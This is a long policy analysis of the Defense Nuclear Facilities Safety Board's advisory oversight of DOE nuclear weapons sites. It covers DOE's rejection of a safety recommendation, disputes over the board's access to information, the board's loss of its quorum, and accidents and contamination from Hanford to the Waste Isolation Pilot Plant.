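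Some evidence suggests that this worked. According to Offenhauer, successive Secretaries of Energy accepted every formal recommendation the board made in its first two decades and drew up a plan for each. One led DOE to create its Central Technical Authorities.

But a perfect acceptance record is fairly weak evidence. The board may have recommended mainly what it expected DOE to accept, and DOE could accept advice without carrying it out. The pressure on DOE to accept also depends on whether anyone in Congress or the press cares about a refusal.

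### The rejection of Recommendation 2019-2

The Savannah River Site still handles tritium for the weapons programme. On 11 June 2019 the board issued Recommendation 2019-2, which called for better safety management there and robust controls against very high radiation doses. The board was concerned that an accident could cause acute radiation sickness or death in a significant number of people.

NNSA had commented on a draft of the recommendation in April. In its letter to the Secretary, the Board welcomed the work NNSA was already doing but concluded that the recommendation was still necessary (DNFSB 2019).

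The Secretary asked NNSA's administrator, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, to respond, and on 10 September she rejected the whole recommendation on his behalf. *In Troubling Move, DOE for First Time Rejects Safety Board Recommendation* (2019), an article by SRS Watch, a group that monitors the site, called the rejection unprecedented.

The board reaffirmed its recommendation on 5 December, noting that DOE officials had not disputed its technical analysis when they briefed the board in October (DNFSB 2019). It accepted that DOE's plans were aimed at the right problems but doubted that they would fully address the danger to workers, even in the long term.

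The board's chairman, Bruce Hamilton, voted against sending the letter. In *RFBA by Board Member Roberson to send Recommendation 2019-2 Reaffirmation Letter*, Hamilton (2019) wrote that nothing in DOE's briefing had changed his view that the recommendation was unnecessary.

Gordon-Hagerty refused again on 3 January 2020, within the 30-day limit. In the refusal letter, the National Nuclear Security Administration (2020) argued that the facilities already gave the public and workers adequate protection. The high doses came from deliberately cautious calculations, which help engineers choose safety controls and do not predict what workers would receive. The agency also considered the recommendation redundant, because work already under way, including plans for a new building designed to withstand earthquakes, would address the board's concerns.

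DOE may also have rejected the recommendation because most of the people at risk worked for DOE or its contractors. *DOE Report to Congress Steers Clear of DNFSB Battle* (Leone, 2020) reported that the board feared it had. NNSA denied that the limits of the board's authority had played any part in its decision.

NNSA may have been right about the engineering, since a cautious calculation does not predict the likely outcome and the board's own chairman saw no need for the recommendation. The procedure is harder to defend. The law gives the Secretary a second chance to consider the board's advice, but the official who made both decisions ran the organisation that needed the tritium. The public also had to wait for formal notice, because the 30-day limit covers only the decision and not its publication. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Notice of Availability of the Report on the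 Secretary of Energy's Final Decision* (2020) appeared in the Federal Register on 11 June 2020, exactly a year after the recommendation.

The board kept pressing the issue after the rejection. Later that month its staff criticised NNSA's planned improvements, according to SRS Watch (2020). In October 2023 the board required DOE to report every year on its progress with safety upgrades at the tritium facilities. DOE missed the 4 April 2026 deadline for one of these reports. Later that April, Sosson still listed the recommendation among the ongoing nuclear safety priorities. More than six years after the refusal, the board had no way to make DOE adopt the controls it wanted.

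### The delay over Recommendation 2020-1

Recommendation 2020-1 deals with DOE's nuclear safety requirements, and the board remains concerned about how DOE manages ageing infrastructure. The Secretary accepted the recommendation in 2021, and DOE wrote an implementation plan. On 29 April 2026, however, the board complained to the Secretary that DOE had neither delivered items it had promised in the plan nor communicated with the board about them.

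On the ordinary timetable, DOE would have completed the plan by about 2023. The law allows more time if the Secretary gives Congress the reasons and an expected completion date. The board can also report the delay to Congress, but it cannot impose a new deadline on DOE.

This kind of delay can be easier for DOE than a rejection, because the Secretary does not have to publish a refusal, defend it against the board's reply or make a second decision. The delay also comes at a bad time for the board, because DOE is rewriting many of its safety requirements.

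### The acceptance record

DOE rejected one of the board's recommendations in 2019, so some older pages are out of date in saying that it has never done so. That claim was already debatable. In a notice, the Department of Energy (2011) recorded the board's view that DOE had rejected the part of a recommendation on the Hanford waste treatment plant that concerned whether the plant and the site's waste tanks could provide representative samples of the waste.

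There seems to be no published count of all the recommendations since 1989 and how many DOE accepted, partly accepted or rejected. DOE accepted all of them in the first 20 years, and Recommendation 2019-2 was the first it rejected outright. As of September 2025, the board's latest recommendation was from January 2024, according to GAO. It concerned the transport of radioactive materials within Los Alamos, where the laboratory had not analysed accidents such as a vehicle crashing off a steep cliff.

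A full count would be useful, but it would not measure how much safer the facilities became. Recommendation 2020-1 would count as accepted even though DOE has not finished the work.

### How the board scores on the five elements

The board does best on public access to information. It publishes its recommendations, its letters and the votes of individual members. Its 14 resident inspectors also produced 249 weekly reports in fiscal year 2025, according to DNFSB (2026). Glenn's objection still applies to classified work, and the board cannot publish information that other laws protect, such as DOE's internal deliberations.

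The Board is largely independent of DOE, which does not choose its members or its topics. It is less independent of the President, who can weaken it by leaving seats empty. If the President has not nominated a replacement within 180 days of a member's term ending, the President only has to send the Senate Armed Services Committee a report explaining why and giving a plan for making the nomination. If there is still no nomination 90 days later, the President must keep sending reports.

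The board has good expertise but has had management problems. In 2025 it had about 110 staff, roughly 65 per cent of them in technical posts. In 2018, outside reviewers blamed divisions among board members for poor morale and the agency's declining effectiveness. The Government Accountability Office found that by 2025 the board had fully addressed 36 of 41 recommendations for improving its management.

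The board has strong legal powers of review. It stations staff at five of the ten sites, and DOE typically gives it more than 3,000 documents a year. In practice, though, it depends on DOE for access to meetings and databases, and since late 2025 DOE has refused or withdrawn some of that access.

The board has no enforcement power over safety. A court can enforce the board's subpoenas for evidence and testimony, but the board's statute sets no penalty for a Secretary of Energy who misses a deadline, ignores a binding reporting requirement or abandons an accepted plan.

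## What happens when the department stops cooperating with the safety board?

The safety board can only advise on what it knows, and it depends on DOE for most of its information. Twice since 2018, the department has restricted what the board may see. The first time, Congress changed the law and the two agencies eventually reached an agreement. The second dispute began in 2025, after the board had lost its quorum, and was still going on in November 2026.

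### Order 140.1

In May 2018 DOE adopted Order 140.1, a directive on how its staff and contractors should deal with the board. Crosscut's *Trump limits access of board overseeing safety at Hanford site* (2019) describes three restrictions. DOE could decide which facilities the board was allowed to examine. The board's staff could no longer see draft documents or attend internal meetings. DOE and contractor employees needed the department's permission to talk to the board's staff.

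The order removed lower-level facilities from the board's oversight. According to the board's technical staff, one of them was the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, where DOE buries waste from weapons work. ProPublica's *Nuclear safety board slams energy department plan to weaken oversight* (2018) reports that an NNSA official promised board members some continued access to these facilities, but the members still found the limit unacceptable. Half of the board's 41 technical reports up to then had dealt explicitly with workers' safety. In 2012, for example, the board had recommended decontaminating a building at Savannah River where a fire could have exposed more than 1,000 workers to radiation thousands of times above recommended annual limits.

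The board held a public hearing on the order on 28 August 2018. Its technical director, Chris Roscetti, testified that DOE had left four recent requests unanswered, as Scientific American reported. One was for information the staff needed to check whether a worker's safety complaint at Los Alamos was true, and another was for documents on the safety problems of adding a shift there to increase production. DOE officials denied that they were changing their approach to safety and refused to put the order on hold, according to Insurance Journal (2018).

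The officials were right that the order was about the board, not the safety rules. But it let DOE choose which of its own problems an outsider could look into.

### How Congress and the agencies repaired the damage

Congress responded in the defence act for fiscal 2020, which became law on 20 December 2019. The act strengthened the board's right of access and limited the Secretary's grounds for refusing it. It also barred the board from publishing any deliberative information it receives, meaning advice and drafts that officials produce before a decision. This suggests that the board has a right to see such information.

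GAO reviewed the order as well. According to the DNFSB, the auditors found that DOE had wrongly claimed the right to decide what access was appropriate. They also found that, even before the amendment, the law had not barred the board from seeing drafts. In October 2020, GAO faulted both agencies for not working together effectively to clarify their roles.

DOE replaced the order with a revised version, Order 140.1A, but the agencies also disagreed about what the new order meant. At the direction of the House Appropriations Committee, they signed a memorandum of understanding on 17 February 2022 and added a more detailed agreement that June. DOE refused none of the board's requests in 2021 or the first half of 2022, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 33 No. 28*. In July 2025, the board told Congress that it had no denials to report for the first half of that year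 either (DNFSB, 2025).

Advisory oversight therefore survived its first test, but restoring cooperation was slow. Congress took 19 months to change the law, and the agencies took another 26 months to agree on how to work together. The board had at least three members throughout, so it could still vote and make formal recommendations.

### A board of one

The board first lacked a quorum from October 2023 to July 2024. It lost its quorum again on 31 January 2025, after its chair, Joyce Connery, retired. According to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025), the acting chairman, Thomas Summers, left on 18 October 2025 at the end of a second term. Patricia Lee, whose term runs until October 2027, is the only member left.

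The act that restored the board's access also made it easier for the board to run out of members. Before that, a member whose term had expired could stay until a successor took office, as the amendment history in Counsel Stack's *42 U.S.C. § 2286* shows. Now a member can stay only if the board would otherwise lose its quorum. Board officials told GAO that the aim was to replace members who were not working well together. In 2025 the board had already lost its quorum, so the rule perversely prevented Summers from staying on.

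In December 2022, Congress allowed the chairperson to exercise the board's powers without a quorum for up to a year, in consultation with another member. To make a recommendation or open an investigation, the chairperson must first notify the defence committees in Congress, wait 30 days and get another member to agree. The one-year period ended on 31 January 2026. The power to make recommendations may have lapsed earlier, when Summers left, because Lee then had no colleague who could agree to one.

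Most of the agency's daily work does not require a quorum. Its staff still inspect sites, review designs and write to DOE about problems. Before leaving, Summers delegated to senior officials the authority to set reporting requirements, which bind the Secretary. The board can also still warn Congress, as it did in the summer of 2026 about a fire at Los Alamos in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet for handling plutonium. The board counted it as the fourth preventable glovebox fire there since 2023 (Horwath 2026, *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos*).

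The board cannot issue a formal recommendation, so it cannot make the Secretary publicly accept or reject its advice. Officials told GAO that the board could not hold hearings either, although the statute allows fewer than three members to hold them. The chairperson, or a member the chairperson has designated, must sign any subpoena. Nuclear News calls Lee the acting chair, but Lee signs the board's letters as a member, so DOE might contest a subpoena from Lee.

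In 2025, DOE officials told GAO that the state of the DNFSB did not affect their daily dealings with it. By April 2026, according to the board, some career officials were citing its lack of a quorum as the reason DOE had not answered certain requests. The board replied that DOE must cooperate with or without a quorum, and that the board had properly delegated some of its functions.

The officials' argument has some basis in the statute. The law gives access to whatever "the Board considers necessary", and a board without a quorum arguably cannot decide what it considers necessary. The chairperson's temporary powers, which have expired, also covered the section on access. But this reading would let a President suspend the board's right to information by not nominating anyone. Congress is unlikely to have intended that when it was strengthening the same right.

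### From silence to refusal

After the board lost its quorum, DOE at first failed to answer its requests and only later refused them. In July 2025 the board asked for a briefing every six months on how the department would keep its nuclear safety oversight adequate and independent while it reorganised. The first was due in August, but DOE never scheduled it.

If DOE makes a decision while the board is waiting for a response, the delay can do as much damage as a refusal. This happened at PULSE, an underground laboratory in Nevada where NNSA carries out subcritical experiments, which test nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The board's staff were worried that NNSA might exempt the laboratory from requirements on automatic fire suppression, protecting lives in a fire and underground facilities, and they tried for five months to discuss it with NNSA. During that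 time, NNSA's leaders conditionally approved the exemption, although the agency's own expert analysis had concluded that it was not technically justifiable, according to the DNFSB (2026). The board could still comment afterwards, but too late to influence the decision.

In the same report to Congress, dated 6 January 2026, the board wrote that the Secretary had not formally denied it anything. NNSA had removed the board's staff from a regular call with its sites about safety and operations, and on 28 January it refused to let them back. Without telling them, it stopped sending them reports from its Nevada office the next day and cut off their access to that office's databases in February.

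### The memorandum of 10 March 2026

After these first refusals, James McConnell of NNSA and Greg Sosson of the clean-up office sent DOE's field office managers a memorandum of legal guidance. They wrote that field offices had sometimes complained of requests that went beyond the board's authority, and explained how to handle such requests. The board attached the memorandum and its own objections to its letter of 29 April.

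| Issue | McConnell and Sosson's position | The board's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides jurisdiction | DOE may refuse requests that it judges to be outside the board's authority | The board decides what it needs; the Secretary may refuse only individuals who lack a clearance or do not need the information for their duties |
| Draft rules | DOE will not share drafts or deliberative information, because the board may review only rules currently in force | Congress confirmed the board's right to deliberative information when it barred the board from publishing it |
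| Weapons information | The safety of nuclear weapons is outside the board's functions | The next sentence of the statute gives the board any weapons information it needs for its other work |
| Referral to headquarters | Staff who doubt a request should hold back the information and send the request to headquarters and its lawyers | Holding back information is incompatible with "prompt and unfettered" access and has caused delays and denials |

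DOE has a good case on some points. It owns the sites, so it is responsible for their safety and security whatever the board advises, including for classified information and buildings with no nuclear defence work. McConnell and Sosson were also right that the board's staff cannot direct operations. If inspectors could change a hazardous job halfway through, workers might not know whose instructions to follow.

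The memorandum also invokes executive privilege, which keeps advice to the President and senior officials confidential. The usual justification is that people give franker advice in private. If DOE's engineers expected an outside body to read all their drafts, they might put fewer doubts in writing, which would also harm safety.

But this argument is weaker against the board than it would be against the press, because the board belongs to the executive branch and is not allowed to publish deliberative information. DOE had also accepted the board's right to such information in Order 140.1A and in the 2022 agreement. McConnell and Sosson told the field offices to follow the new memorandum wherever it conflicted with existing orders, until DOE could revise those orders. Although DOE can override its own orders this way, it cannot override an act of Congress.

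The memorandum's argument about draft rules depends on the word "currently", which is not in the statute. The statute requires the board to review "all applicable" DOE orders and regulations, which the memorandum changes to "currently applicable" ones. The board must also recommend necessary changes to the standards. It could do this after DOE had issued them, but the department would then have to reopen a decision it had just made. While preparing the large revision that began as Project Velocity, DOE also stopped using its established system for comments on directives, in which both the board and the department's own safety experts took part.

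Jurisdiction is the most important of the four issues, because whoever decides it can settle most of the others. Some cases are unclear, since one site can have both defence nuclear facilities and ordinary buildings. If the board decided alone, it might ask for too much, but DOE might exclude whatever it did not want to discuss. Congress gave the decision to the board, with narrow exceptions. One exception lets DOE refuse information to people who do not need it for their duties, and DOE could try to stretch this to cover whole subjects. But when DOE claimed a similar power in 2018, Congress responded by limiting its grounds for refusal, which leaves the board with the stronger legal argument.

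Sending hard cases to headquarters seems reasonable, but the memorandum requires it for any request a field official is unsure about and sets no deadline for a decision. The board's acting general counsel sent legal objections to DOE's and NNSA's lawyers on 18 March and asked for a meeting. The lawyers had not replied by 29 April.

### The electrical testers at Pantex

The dispute almost immediately stopped a safety review of the electrical testers at Pantex. The plant's safety basis relies on these testers to check certain weapon components, but they could also send a stray current into a weapon.

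The board's staff planned to review the testers' safety and asked for 33 documents: 16 from Pantex, 13 from Sandia National Laboratories and four from NNSA's headquarters. NNSA cooperated at first. The staff discussed the testers at Pantex on 28 and 29 January 2026 and with Sandia on 10 February.

On 11 March, the day after the date on the memorandum, NNSA paused its support and stopped providing documents to determine whether the review was within the jurisdiction of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. It had still not given the board an answer when the board reported to Congress four months later.

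NNSA had a legitimate legal question, because the testers work on weapon components and weapon safety is outside the board's functions. But the board wanted to know whether the testers endangered the plant and its workers. It pointed to a congressional report from the early 1990s, which said that the board would sometimes need weapons information and that the Secretary was expected to provide it. Even if NNSA was right to check, four months is a long time to leave a possible hazard without outside review.

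The board also had reason to look closely at Pantex because workers there had made allegations about quality checks on components that keep nuclear explosives safe during this kind of work. The board investigated and in October 2025 sent DOE 19 opportunities for improvement. DOE missed its 15 April 2026 deadline to respond.

### Eight explicit denials

Staff from the board and its inspector general's office discussed the refusals with the Nevada office's general counsel on 16 April, according to DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026). In a 29 April letter to Energy Secretary Chris Wright, the board listed twelve unresolved requests from its staff and asked him either to plan how DOE would meet them or to refuse them formally.

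Wright did not reply by the deadline of 30 May. A formal refusal would have been useful to the board because the Secretary must report it to Congress. DOE can leave a request unanswered and so withhold the information without putting its reasons on record.

On 10 July the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board told Congress that its access problems were the most significant in its history. It listed eight explicit denials in the first half of 2026, all by NNSA.

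| What NNSA denied | Reason it gave |
|---|---|
| A place on its regular safety and operations call | The call was only for NNSA staff and contractors |
| Full reports from its Nevada office | Parts did not concern defence nuclear facilities |
| The full schedule of safety-basis work in Nevada | Parts did not concern defence nuclear facilities |
| Weekly reports from its office at the Y-12 weapons plant | They contained deliberative information |
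| A place at meetings on planned infrastructure upgrades | The meetings came before decisions and were largely about other kinds of facility |
| Technical reviews behind the Pantex exemptions | They were strictly for internal use |
| A place at meetings on subcritical experiments | An "internal review" had decided against it |
| The schedule of subcritical experiments | It went beyond the board's mission |

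None of these reasons is about a security clearance. The last comes closest to the other ground in the statute, that a person does not need the information for their duties. But the board wanted the schedule to plan its oversight of hazardous work at defence nuclear facilities, which is clearly part of its job.

NNSA did send the board's staff the slides from the safety call and redacted versions of the Nevada documents. The board objected that the slides left out some of what people said on the call and that the redactions hid important safety information. An outsider cannot easily judge that complaint, and without the full documents, the board itself cannot be sure what it is missing.

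The last four denials in the table came after the board's letter to Wright. Board staff had observed the infrastructure meetings since NNSA began them ten years earlier, and had regularly received the schedule of experiments until February 2025. The board also listed requests and overdue reports that DOE had never openly refused, calling them "constructive denials". DOE answered three of the board's reporting requirements during the half-year but met none of the outstanding commitments in its plans to carry out the board's recommendations.

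### The suspended reports

In July 2026 the public also lost access to much of the information about the sites. The board announced on its website that it was not posting technical documents, including its resident inspectors' weekly reports and its monthly site reports. It said this was because it was working with DOE on the "document sensitivity review process", according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*.

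Such a review can be justified, since details about a weapons plant may be sensitive even if they are not classified. The board did not say that DOE had ordered it to stop publishing. But publication is one of the few ways an adviser without enforcement power can put pressure on a department, and the weekly reports were the board's most regular publication. A long suspension would weaken the board on public access to information, the part of oversight where it had done best.

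At least one staff report reached the press again in the autumn. ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP experienced two ‘near misses’ in August, DNFSB says* (2026) used a September report to describe two narrowly avoided accidents at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant. It isn't clear whether the board has resumed regular publication.

### Why the second dispute is harder to end

A spokesperson for the board told ExchangeMonitor that DOE had not responded to the July report by 23 July. In August Senator Patty Murray insisted to the Seattle Times that the board must be able to enter facilities, investigate and report (quoted in SRS Watch, *DOE’s Illegal Attacks Against DNFSB Safety Oversight Board*, 2026). On 23 November the board still lacked full access to the Nevada site (Neugeboren, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, 2026).

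Congress could step in again, as it did in 2019, but the law already gives the board a strong right of access. Restating that right would achieve little if DOE does not accept that the board decides what access the board needs. Congress would probably have to specify what happens when the Secretary refuses, or let someone outside DOE settle disputes about jurisdiction. As of mid-2026, Congress had not changed the quorum rule since 2022.

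New members would also help, because a quorum would let the board make formal recommendations again. But by late July 2026 President Trump had announced no plans to nominate anyone. In October 2025 Summers understood that a couple of people were being vetted, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 40*. The board also went without a quorum for nine months under President Biden, so the neglect predates this administration. The White House doesn't seem to want to close the agency, since it asked Congress for $45 million for the board in fiscal 2027, up from $42 million the year before.

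Filling a seat could take a long time even with a nominee. Summers and Lee each waited about two years between the White House's first contact and Senate confirmation. Lee's term ends in October 2027, and Lee could not stay on under the 2019 rule because there is no quorum to preserve. If the Senate has confirmed nobody by then, the board will have no members.

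## What does the safety record of the self-regulated sites show?

The importance of the safety board's loss of access depends on how well DOE and its predecessors have maintained safety when nobody could force them to. Their sites have done a great deal of damage, but it is less clear how much of it self-regulation caused. The weapons complex also operated in secret and under pressure to produce, and either condition can make a plant dangerous under any regulator.

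There is no pair of similar plants, one licensed and one not, to compare. The next best method is to ask, in particular cases, who knew about the hazard, who could have stopped the work, and why they didn't. Secrecy is to blame if outsiders would have acted but nobody told them, and production pressure is to blame if managers knew and carried on to meet a target. The lack of an outside regulator adds to the harm when the only people who could stop the work also needed its output.

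### Cold War contamination

From 1944 the Hanford site dissolved irradiated fuel to extract plutonium, and its stacks released radioactive iodine. The iodine settled on grass, passed into cows' milk and collected in children's thyroid glands. In 1994 the government-funded Hanford Environmental Dose Reconstruction Project estimated that the site had released roughly 700,000 curies of radioactive iodine, most of it before 1948. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a licensed commercial reactor, released about 15 curies.

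Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so Hanford could have avoided most of the releases by letting the fuel cool for longer. But the government wanted plutonium quickly, so Hanford did not wait. In December 1949, in an experiment called the Green Run, operators deliberately processed fuel that had cooled for only 16 days and released about 8,000 curies of iodine-131. The aim was apparently to practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants from the air. People downwind learned of the experiment only after DOE made thousands of pages of old documents public in 1986.

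The effect on their health is uncertain. In a study for the CDC, researchers at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center examined 3,440 people who had been young children near Hanford at the time, and found that thyroid disease was no more common among those with higher estimated doses. National Research Council reviewers thought the draft conclusions were too confident, since nobody can know exactly how much milk a particular child drank in 1945. The damage to the ground is clearer. Hanford's 177 underground tanks hold about 56 million gallons of waste, and DOE believes that more than a third of the tanks have leaked.

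In 1984, neighbours of the Fernald uranium plant in Ohio learned that it had released nearly 300 pounds of uranium dust through faulty dust collectors and that uranium had reached wells outside the fence. Officials had known about the wells since 1981. A later study for the CDC estimated that Fernald released about 310,000 kilograms of uranium into the air between 1951 and 1988, though most of the neighbours' radiation dose came from radon that escaped from two waste silos. The CDC estimated that the releases would raise lung cancer deaths nearby by 1 to 12 per cent. DOE settled the neighbours' lawsuit for $78 million in 1989.

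Workers were closer to the material, and in 2000 Congress set up a compensation programme for those who had fallen ill after working in the weapons complex. It has since paid out more than $20 billion. That sum doesn't measure the harm, because the law presumes that radiation caused certain cancers in groups of workers whose doses nobody can reconstruct. But the poor records are partly a failure of self-regulation, since the body that ran the plants also decided what to measure.

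### The raid on Rocky Flats

On 6 June 1989, more than 70 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) searched Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver where Rockwell International made plutonium pits for DOE. They suspected Rockwell of illegally disposing of hazardous waste with DOE's knowledge. To get the search warrant, they cited a 1986 DOE memo that described some of the plant's waste facilities as illegal.

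Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million. Prosecutors did not prove an allegation that workers had secretly burned waste at night in an incinerator that was officially out of use. They also charged no individuals, although members of the grand jury wanted to indict several, including DOE employees. A House subcommittee under Representative Howard Wolpe investigated the plea bargain and criticised it in January 1993.

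Rocky Flats is the closest thing in the Cold War record to a test of outside regulation. DOE had long maintained that the federal hazardous-waste law did not apply to its weapons plants, but in 1984 a federal court ruled, in a case about Y-12, that it did. Rocky Flats then had an outside regulator for part of its waste, while its secrecy and production targets stayed the same. The plant kept breaking the law for years, but the change eventually gave the agents a legal reason to enter, which they would not have had if their concern had been the plant's nuclear safety.

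DOE stopped plutonium work at Rocky Flats later in 1989 and never resumed it.

### Which of the three causes did the damage?

Secrecy explains the Green Run best. An outside regulator with security clearances might well have allowed it as a military experiment, but families who knew about it could at least have stopped drinking local milk. Production pressure explains most of Hanford's other early releases and much of what went wrong at Fernald. Rocky Flats is the strongest case for an outside regulator, because DOE's own staff had identified the problem three years before the raid and the department let the problem continue.

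The causes also reinforced each other. Managers under pressure can neglect safety for longer if nobody outside can see it, and classification made it easy to keep outsiders away.

A licence would not have prevented all of this. Until 1975 the licensing body would have been the Atomic Energy Commission itself, and environmental law was weak everywhere. Licensed companies also caused serious contamination. In July 1979 a dam failed at a uranium mill in Church Rock, New Mexico, and about 94 million gallons of radioactive liquid ran into a river that Navajo families used for their livestock. The state had licensed the mill under an agreement with the NRC.

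### The halt at Los Alamos

Later cases are better evidence about the present system, because by then DOE had written nuclear safety rules and Congress had created the safety board. One involves PF-4, the plutonium facility at Los Alamos, where the danger was a criticality, an accidental nuclear chain reaction. This can happen when workers put too much plutonium too close together, and the burst of radiation can kill anyone nearby. Criticality accidents killed three people at Los Alamos between 1945 and 1958.

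In August 2011, technicians at PF-4 put eight plutonium rods side by side for a photograph, which broke the limits for that workspace. A supervisor who noticed told them to move the rods apart, although the safe response was to leave the room first. Patrick Malone of the Center for Public Integrity, a news organisation, reported in 2017 that many of the laboratory's criticality specialists left after the incident, some because they thought managers did not take their advice seriously.

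NNSA's reviewers had criticised the laboratory's criticality safety programme for years. In May 2013 the safety board's staff examined it and found significant departures from DOE's own requirements. On 27 June the laboratory's director, Charles McMillan, paused work in the facility. Work resumed in stages, some of it not until 2016 or later. According to Malone, the laboratory had estimated that a shutdown would cost $1.36 million a day in lost productivity.

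No criticality occurred, and the pause harmed nobody. To the laboratory's credit, its director, who worked for the contractor, stopped the country's only plant for making pits without an order from anyone. Defenders of self-regulation say it should work this way. But NNSA could have ordered a stop at any time after the photograph, and it left the plant running for almost two years with fewer and fewer specialists. The board had no power to order a stop. An earlier and shorter stop might have cost less, since the laboratory had to rebuild its criticality staff while the plant stood idle.

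### The 2014 release at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), DOE's burial site for weapons waste, is a salt mine half a mile deep. On 5 February 2014 a truck caught fire underground. Nine days later a drum of waste burst and released radioactive material. An air monitor detected it and the ventilation switched to filters, but some contaminated air leaked past the dampers and reached the surface.

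The drum came from Los Alamos, where a contractor had mixed nitrate salts, which feed fires, with a wheat-based cat litter to soak up liquid. The specialists had intended a mineral litter, but the written procedure called for an organic one. The mixture slowly heated until the drum burst. DOE's investigators found that workers packing the drums had reported that some were foaming and giving off yellow smoke, and that supervisors had let the work continue.

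By late April, Claims Journal (2014) was reporting 21 contaminated workers. Each received at most about the dose of a chest X-ray. According to Insurance Journal, the safety board's chairman, Peter Winokur, told two senators that the contamination was minor but "greater than necessary" because of a poor initial response. He also considered the truck fire preventable. In 2011, the board's staff had criticised the mine's fire protection.

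DOE investigated the release itself and criticized its own people harshly. Ted Wyka, the head of its investigation board, said the root cause was a decline in safety management and safety culture. The investigators also blamed poor maintenance and inadequate oversight, and they had found similar failings behind the truck fire. A department that only wanted to protect itself would not have published these findings. But the findings came after the accident, and the officials who should have caught the problems beforehand worked for the office that needed WIPP open.

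The contractor had already suspended underground work because of the fire, and the release then contaminated the mine, so nobody had to argue for a shutdown. WIPP buried no waste for almost three years, until January 2017, and the recovery cost roughly $500 million. New Mexico, which penalised DOE over the release, also had to agree to the reopening.

WIPP is an awkward example for supporters of outside regulation, partly because it already had more outside regulators than most DOE sites. The EPA certifies that the site can contain the waste for thousands of years, New Mexico issues its hazardous-waste permit, and federal mine inspectors visit it. But DOE alone approved the safety basis, which included the analysis of what might happen if a drum burst.

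The second concerns the rush at Los Alamos. The laboratory was trying to clear its drums by 30 June 2014, a deadline DOE had agreed with New Mexico after a wildfire came close to the site. Some of the production pressure therefore came from a regulator, which had a good reason to want the waste gone.

### Fires at Los Alamos, 2023 to 2026

On 15 June 2026, workers at PF-4 were heating a resin in a furnace inside a glovebox, to test a step in recovering the radioactive metal americium. They left the furnace running under a permit for unattended work and came back to smoke and flames. They shut it down, set off the alarm and left. DNFSB's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026) records no injuries and no spread of contamination. The resin held no nuclear material and burned itself out. It was unclear why it ignited, since the furnace's programmed temperatures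 should have kept it well below its ignition point.

How the laboratory had managed the risk matters more than this small fire. Most of the gloveboxes lack the automatic fire suppression that DOE's standards specify. In about 2017, the site's management approved having a fire specialist evaluate the work in each glovebox and recommend other precautions instead. According to the DNFSB inspectors, no specialist had adequately evaluated the work involved in any of the four preventable fires since January 2023. In three of them, someone had changed the work in a way that added a fire hazard, and nobody had reviewed the change.

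An outside regulator might have accepted the same substitute, since the NRC also allows alternatives to its standard requirements. But a substitute that depends on people reviewing every change needs someone to check that they do, and it was the safety board's inspectors who noticed the pattern across the four fires. NNSA's local office did refuse to agree to a different glovebox evaluation about three months before the June fire, partly because the hazard analysis was inadequate, according to the DNFSB (2026). Such a refusal helps when an evaluation is bad, but not when work is done without one.

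The facility's wider safety analysis was also out of date. In August 2025 it still followed a 1994 standard, although DOE had issued a new one in 2014. The contractor's draft replacement for the analysis, submitted in April 2024, relied more heavily on the building's fire suppression system (DNFSB, 2025). The board concluded that October that parts of the safety case rested on assumptions nobody could verify. It also found that DOE was putting upgrades to the plant's capabilities ahead of safety projects, according to *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025). The delayed projects included improvements to the gloveboxes and protection against fires after an earthquake. This looks like production pressure, since Congress wants 30 pits a year from PF-4 by 2030.

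In a smaller incident on 6 January 2026, an overheated electromagnet began to smoke under a glovebox, and the laboratory evacuated about 250 workers (Mencinger 2026, *Workers contaminated at Los Alamos National Laboratory as glovebox window removed*).

None of these events put the public in danger, but a large fire could. KUNM's *U.S. underestimates peril if Los Alamos were to leak plutonium, study says* (2026) describes research suggesting that an accident at Los Alamos could kill more people than the government has estimated.

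### The hoists at WIPP

On 18 June 2025 the safety board warned DOE in writing about the reliability of the shafts and hoists that WIPP workers would use to escape from the mine, according to DNFSB's *Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) Report for September 2025* (2025).

On 9 December, DOE acknowledged in its reply that all the hoists had problems because of their age, but said that "these reliability issues do not present safety risks to employees". ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP management tells DNFSB old hoist not a safety concern* (2026) notes that the department put these words in bold. DOE also said that federal mine inspectors had issued no citation over the operation of any active hoist since 2019, and that it was planning a new hoist for personnel.

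Equipment problems that began in May 2026, including trouble with two old hoists, stopped work at WIPP for nearly two months, according to ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP resumes operations after hoist failures as DOE, New Mexico talk* (2026).

On 19 August, two weeks after the contractor announced that WIPP was running again, an emergency escape hoist fell about 1,600 feet to the bottom of the mine. The fall would almost certainly have killed anyone inside. Rio Grande Sun's *Feds Offer Explanation for Fallen WIPP Lift* (2026) attributes it to a 20-year-old cable. It was probably one of the two near misses that ExchangeMonitor reported.

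DOE was therefore wrong to reject the board's concern about the hoists eight months earlier. An overseer with enforcement power could have required an inspection of the cables or limited the number of people underground, but it might not have, because the board had questioned the reliability of the hoists in general, not this cable. The mine inspectors are also outsiders, and the clean record from their inspections gave DOE an argument for doing nothing. They have less power at WIPP than at a private mine, because the law governing the site leaves it to the Secretary of Energy to correct the problems they find.

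On 4 December 2026, New Mexico took the stronger step of moving to revoke a permit for WIPP. The state complained about 2,600 deteriorating drums of waste at Los Alamos, according to AP's *New Mexico says 2,600 drums of radioactive waste at US lab* (2026).

The press reported two other events that autumn. *Fire at South Carolina nuclear site triggers emergency* (Tucker and Winkie, 2026) described a fire at the Savannah River National Laboratory, with no contamination outside the building. DOE issued a preliminary notice of violation after a tritium experiment at Sandia gave a small group of workers unplanned radiation doses, according to Occupational Health & Safety (2026). The notice suggests that DOE's internal enforcement still works in some cases.

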